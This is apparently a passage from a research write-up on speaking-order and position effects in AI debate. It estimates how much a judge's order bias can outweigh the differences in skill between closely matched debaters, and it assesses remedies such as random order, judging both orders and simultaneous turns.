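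A judge that must answer "Statement 1" or "Statement 2" may also tend to choose the lower number, which can look like a preference for the first argument. If researchers swap the arguments but always label the first one "Statement 1", the result combines a preference for a label with a preference for a position. Researchers could separate the two by letting each argument keep its number when the order changes.

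To find out what causes the reversal, researchers could have one judge decide debates on the same questions in both formats, with each answer going first half the time. The simultaneous debates would measure the judge's preference for a position. The difference in the first debater's log-odds of winning between the two formats would measure the value of a chance to reply, which is 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9 in the invented example. The sequential debates would have to be written separately for each order, because the replies depend on who speaks first, so the experiment would need many questions to average out differences in quality between debates.

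## Are order effects large enough to decide a debate between closely matched AI systems?

Order effects could decide a debate between closely matched AI systems if judges were as sensitive to order as the jurors in the theft case. With an effect that large, the weaker debater would win most debates in which it had the better place in the order, unless its opponent would win at least 64% of debates with no order effect. Other experiments imply that the better place gives anything from no advantage to a much larger one.

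### Adding skill and order

As before, debater A's log-odds of winning are s + b in the better position and s − b in the worse one, where s is the advantage A has in either position, such as from greater skill or a true answer. If b is larger than s, s − b is negative, and A loses most debates from the worse position despite that advantage. If s is larger, A is more likely than not to win from either position, though order still changes how often it wins.

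Among jurors in the theft case who stated no provisional leaning, Engel and colleagues estimated that moving the incriminating evidence from first to last raised the log-odds of conviction by 1.132. This shift equals 2b, so b is about 0.57, which turns an even contest into 64–36. The standard error of the 1.132 estimate is 0.418, so b could plausibly be as low as 0.16 (54–46) or as high as 0.98 (73–27).

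Researchers often compare AI debaters using Elo ratings, a system from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1, and in general:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

One unit of log-odds therefore equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. An advantage of 0.57 is worth about 98 points.

If A is slightly better than B, with a skill advantage of s = 0.2, A would win 55% of debates with no order effect. With an order effect of b = 0.57, A would win 68% of debates from the better position and 41% from the worse one. If a coin toss decides the positions, A would win 54.6% overall, almost the same as with no order effect. But the coin toss would affect each verdict more than the difference in skill, since the debater in the better position would win 64% of debates and the better debater only 55%.

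### Other estimates of b

In Liu and colleagues' study, accuracy was 63% when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Taken at face value, these figures imply a b of 0.45 and a truth advantage of only 0.08, but differences between the four stories could explain some or all of that b. The reported confidence interval corresponds to a b between 0.23 and 0.65, though it doesn't fully reflect the uncertainty from using so few stories.

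The same arithmetic applies to the small AI judges in Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment. Llama had a substantial truth advantage of 0.65, but its preference for the first argument was larger. Gemma's truth advantage was slightly negative.

| Judges | b | Even contest becomes | Elo points | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurors in the theft case | 0.57 | 64–36 | 98 | – |
| Detective stories, all debates | 0.45 | 61–39 | 78 | 0.08 |
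| Detective stories, no rhetorical technique | 0.93 | 72–28 | 161 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no belief given | 0.96 | 72–28 | 166 | 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B, no belief given | 0.86 | 70–30 | 149 | −0.12 |

#### If the order effect is zero

Some end-of-sequence experiments, such as Qiao and Lagnado's, found no order effect. If b is zero, the debater with s = 0.2 wins 55% of the time whether it speaks first or second.

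These results don't show that b is small enough to ignore, because an order effect too small for Qiao and Lagnado's experiment to detect reliably could still outweigh a small difference in skill. A true gap of 10 points on a 100-point scale could easily have gone undetected in their end-of-sequence group. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, that gap corresponds to a b of about 0.36, which would shift an even contest to 59–41. The debater with s = 0.2 would then win only 46% of debates from the worse position.

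#### AI judges outside debate

Tests in which AI models compare texts other than debates show how much b can differ between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term for three models comparing summaries. All three favoured the summary they read second, with terms of 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these terms are in log-odds and work like b, GPT-4o-mini's preference was as strong as the theft-case jurors', and Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time.

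*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 AI judges on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the answer in one position just 0.2 percentage points more often than an even split. The figure for Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points, which implies a b of at least 0.81. The most advanced models and those that reason before answering generally had less position bias than small, cheap ones, but they still had some.

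Position bias seems to matter most when the two options are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found that verdicts on pairs of scientific papers were more likely to stay the same when the order was swapped if human reviewers had scored the papers further apart, although the relationship was weak. The model predicts this pattern even with a constant b. With b = 0.57, order shifts the win rate by 28 points when s is zero and by 12 points when s is 2.

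### How far apart are AI debaters?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the persuasiveness of four models by having them debate each other on 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Each model argued both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In the simultaneous debates, the judge saw the arguments in both orders, so the win rates mostly reflect skill. The last two columns of the table add a hypothetical order advantage of 0.57.

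| Stronger debater v. weaker debater | Measured win rate | Log-odds | From the better position | From the worse position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 v. Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 1.39 | 88% | 69% |
| o3 v. GPT-4o | 69% | 0.80 | 80% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v. Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 0.53 | 75% | 49% |
| o3 v. Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 0.45 | 73% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 v. GPT-4o | 56% | 0.24 | 69% | 42% |
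| GPT-4o v. Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 0.24 | 69% | 42% |

In four of the six pairs, the weaker debater would win more than half of the debates in which it had the better position. OpenAI's o3 was 98 Elo points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, the second-best debater, which is the same size as the order advantage from the theft case.

These debaters came from three companies and differed noticeably in skill. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, so s is only whatever advantage comes from defending the true answer. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, human judges were right 58% of the time after two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, which corresponds to an s of about 0.3. With a b of 0.57, those judges would be right about 71% of the time when the true answer had the better position and 44% when it had the worse one.

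A larger gap in ability can outweigh the effect of order. In Xu and colleagues' group discussions, which had no separate judge, the stronger agent's answer prevailed in 80% of disagreements when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. This implies an s of 0.87 and a b of 0.51. But these agents were far from closely matched, since the stronger ones answered 62% of questions correctly when working alone and the weaker ones 41%. Xu and colleagues also found that the stronger agent lost less influence by speaking last when the gap in ability was wider, as the model predicts.

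### What do the remedies repair?

#### Random order

If a coin toss decides who speaks first, speaking order doesn't systematically favor either debater or either answer. But each verdict still depends partly on the toss, so researchers need more debates to tell which debater is better. With a difference between debaters of s = 0.2 and no order effect, they need about 790 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With an order effect of b = 0.57 and random order, they need about 920.

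Most of the noise in the verdicts would remain without an order effect, because a single yes-or-no verdict is weak evidence of which of two similar debaters is better. If the verdicts serve as rewards in training, randomising the order stops them from consistently favouring one side, but many individual rewards still go to the worse argument.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that random order is enough. The AI judges often preferred one position in the order, more so in debates than in other formats. But holding every debate in both orders gave about the same average accuracy as using one random order, and only slightly reduced the variance in accuracy.

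Order can have a large effect on individual verdicts even when the average stays the same. Presenting the cases in both orders helps more if it changes how researchers reach a verdict.

#### Judging both orders

One option is to have each debate judged in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two judgments agree. Suppose two independent judges each read one order, with s = 0.2 and b = 0.57. They agree in 47% of debates, and A wins 60% of those. The order effect cancels in the accepted verdicts, because the log-odds that an accepted verdict favours A are (s + b) + (s − b) = 2s. More than half the debates have no winner, but about half would have none even without an order effect, because the judges would often disagree by chance.

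Researchers can avoid discarding debates if the judge gives a probability for each side. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a tournament in which each pair of debaters meets four times, so that each defends the correct answer and the incorrect one from both positions. The debater with the higher total of the judge's log-probabilities wins. If t is the advantage of defending the correct answer, A's log-odds in the four debates are:

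- correct answer, better position: s + t + b
- correct answer, worse position: s + t − b
- incorrect answer, better position: s − t + b
- incorrect answer, worse position: s − t − b

The sum is 4s because the effects of position and truth cancel, which makes it useful for ranking debaters by skill. But a judge who wants to know which answer is true should add only debates in which each debater keeps the same answer, so that the effect of truth doesn't cancel.

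Swapping the order on the page works only for simultaneous debates. For their sequential debates, Carro and colleagues instead ran a new debate with the other model opening. The new debate contains different arguments, so chance differences in their quality add noise.

#### Simultaneous turns

With simultaneous turns, neither debater can answer the other's argument from the same round, which can matter a great deal. In the 2025 sequential debates, the second debater won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. With 290 debates per pairing, statistical significance requires about 162 wins, or 56%, so the advantage of going second in those five pairings was probably at least about 0.24 in log-odds.

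Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judges' accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates, and took this as a sign that the asymmetry between first and second speakers is unimportant. But accuracy is a poor measure of this asymmetry, because the gain when the correct side speaks second nearly cancels the loss when it speaks first. Suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time with no order effect, and the second debater has an advantage of 0.24 in log-odds. The judge would be right 79% of the time when the correct side speaks second and 70% when it speaks first, for an average of 74.7%. The second debater's win rate would show the advantage much more clearly.

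Simultaneous turns don't remove a judge's preference for a position on the page, as the results for Llama and Gemma show. Simultaneous turns also let both debaters end with claims that nobody will challenge.

#### More replies and more judges

Giving the first debater a reply may help a judge who can't follow the subject alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this in training that used an AI judge's verdicts as rewards. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts stayed most reliable during training when the first debater could reply to the second, less so when the second had the last word, and least when only one debater spoke. With the normal judge, the reply made no difference. The reply also gives the first debater both the first and last word, like the prosecution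 in American closing arguments.

Adding judges averages out the noise in single verdicts, but it can also magnify an order effect. The table shows how often the better debater wins if s = 0.2, b = 0.57 and the judges decide independently.

| Procedure | One judge | Majority of nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| All judges see A in the better position | 68% | 88% |
| All judges see A in the worse position | 41% | 29% |
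| Each judge sees a random order | 55% | 61% |
| No order effect | 55% | 62% |

A panel should therefore vary the order in which its judges read the debate. If each judge's order is random, the panel does almost as well as one with no order effect.

Real judges are less independent than this. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, votes weighted by each person's confidence raised human groups' accuracy from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Voting didn't significantly improve the accuracy of panels of AI judges, perhaps because copies of one model make similar mistakes. After a debate, 61% of people's individual judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But keeping only the most confident verdicts would not remove an order effect if a favoured position in the order also made judges more confident.

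Developers can also train AI judges to be less sensitive to order. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a method that rewards a judge for correct verdicts and for giving the same verdict in both orders. The reward for correctness matters because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

### The advantage of the last word

A debater may benefit from speaking last even if the judge weighs evidence perfectly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) showed this with a mathematical model called feature debate. In the model, the world is a long list of facts with numerical values, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each debater proposes an answer, then the two take turns revealing one fact at a time, up to a fixed number each. The judge updates an estimate by Bayes' rule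 after each fact but ignores that the debaters chose which facts to reveal. A debater scores higher the closer the final estimate is to its own answer relative to its opponent's.

The last debater has an advantage because it can choose its final fact after seeing everything else, and its opponent can't respond. Suppose the final estimate is 0.7 if the debater pushing it up goes last, and 0.3 if the debater pushing it down does. Kovařík and Carey proved that any answer between these limits is optimal when the order is random. If the debaters answer 0.4 and 0.6, and the one who answered 0.6 goes last, the estimate of 0.7 is 0.1 from its own answer and 0.3 from its opponent's, so it earns the difference, 0.2. If the other debater goes last, the estimate is 0.3 and that debater earns 0.2. In general, the last debater earns the distance between the two answers.

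The debate's largest possible error is at least half the distance between the limits. With limits of 0.3 and 0.7, that is 0.2, because any true value is at least 0.2 away from one of them. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest testing a debate by reversing the order. If this significantly changes the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from reliably finding the truth.

In the most extreme case, the last speaker always wins. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of facts have the value 1, and the judge thinks facts with that value are rare. Each time a debater reveals one, the judge expects no more and so becomes confident of the opposite answer. At the other extreme, if the facts are independent pieces of evidence for or against an answer, their log-odds add up and order makes no difference.

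A debate can pass the reversal test and still reach the wrong answer. Suppose the true answer depends on 11 facts all having the value 1, but each debater can reveal only 10. The honest debater can't prove its case, and the dishonest one can reveal irrelevant facts, so the false answer wins whichever debater goes first.

In a real debate, a test could fail for two reasons. The judge might favour a position in the order, as the small AI judges did, or the last debater might benefit because the opponent can't reply. Comparing simultaneous and sequential debates on the same questions would separate the two.

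Kovařík and Carey thought that random order or simultaneous turns could easily fix the unfair advantage of speaking last, and recommended measuring that advantage as a warning sign. A research team that randomises the order should still record who spoke last in each debate, because the advantage will not show in the average verdict. Even with random order, debaters have a reason to make bold claims in the last turn, because they know nobody can reply. Kovařík and Carey noted that some real debates might instead favour the first speaker, whose framing could influence how the judge understands everything that follows.

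### Can jury results be applied to AI debate?

The jurors in the theft case could see each piece of evidence only once, while a debate judge can usually reread the transcript. The jurors also had to decide whether guilt was proven beyond a reasonable doubt, while a debate judge only has to pick the better-supported answer. They favoured the side heard last, but the judges of the detective stories seemed to favour the first speaker. Jury experiments can therefore suggest how large b might be for a debate judge, but not which speaking position the judge will favour.

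The theft-case estimate may also be too high. If it shrank as much as the median effect in the 2026 replication project, b would be 0.24 and an even contest would become 56–44. This smaller b would still outweigh a truth advantage (s) of 0.2, but not one of 0.3.

Even when the debaters are closely matched, the judge may favour one answer to the question. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing. If every question were that one-sided, an order effect of b = 0.57 would make the favoured answer win 76% or 91% of the time, depending on the order. That is a shift of 15 points, compared with 28 in an even contest. Order would therefore decide fewer debates than the debaters' overall win rates suggest, and mostly those on questions where the judge was undecided.

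The model also assumes that b is the same whatever the judge already believes. In the 2026 experiment, this held roughly for Qwen but not for Llama, whose b was about 0.9 when its existing belief was true and 0.4 when it was false.

Comparing a b from jurors with an s from AI debates has a further weakness, because log-odds depend on how much judges' impressions vary. Suppose position moves every judge's impression of a debater by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Then b is about 0.57 if impressions have a standard deviation of 16 points, and about 1.13 if the standard deviation is 8 points. The s for a given difference in skill would also double, so the larger of the two would still be larger. But if b comes from a varied group of jurors and s from a more consistent AI judge, the comparison could make order look less important than it is. A fair comparison needs both numbers from the same judges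 and the same debates, with each debater and each answer appearing equally often in each position.
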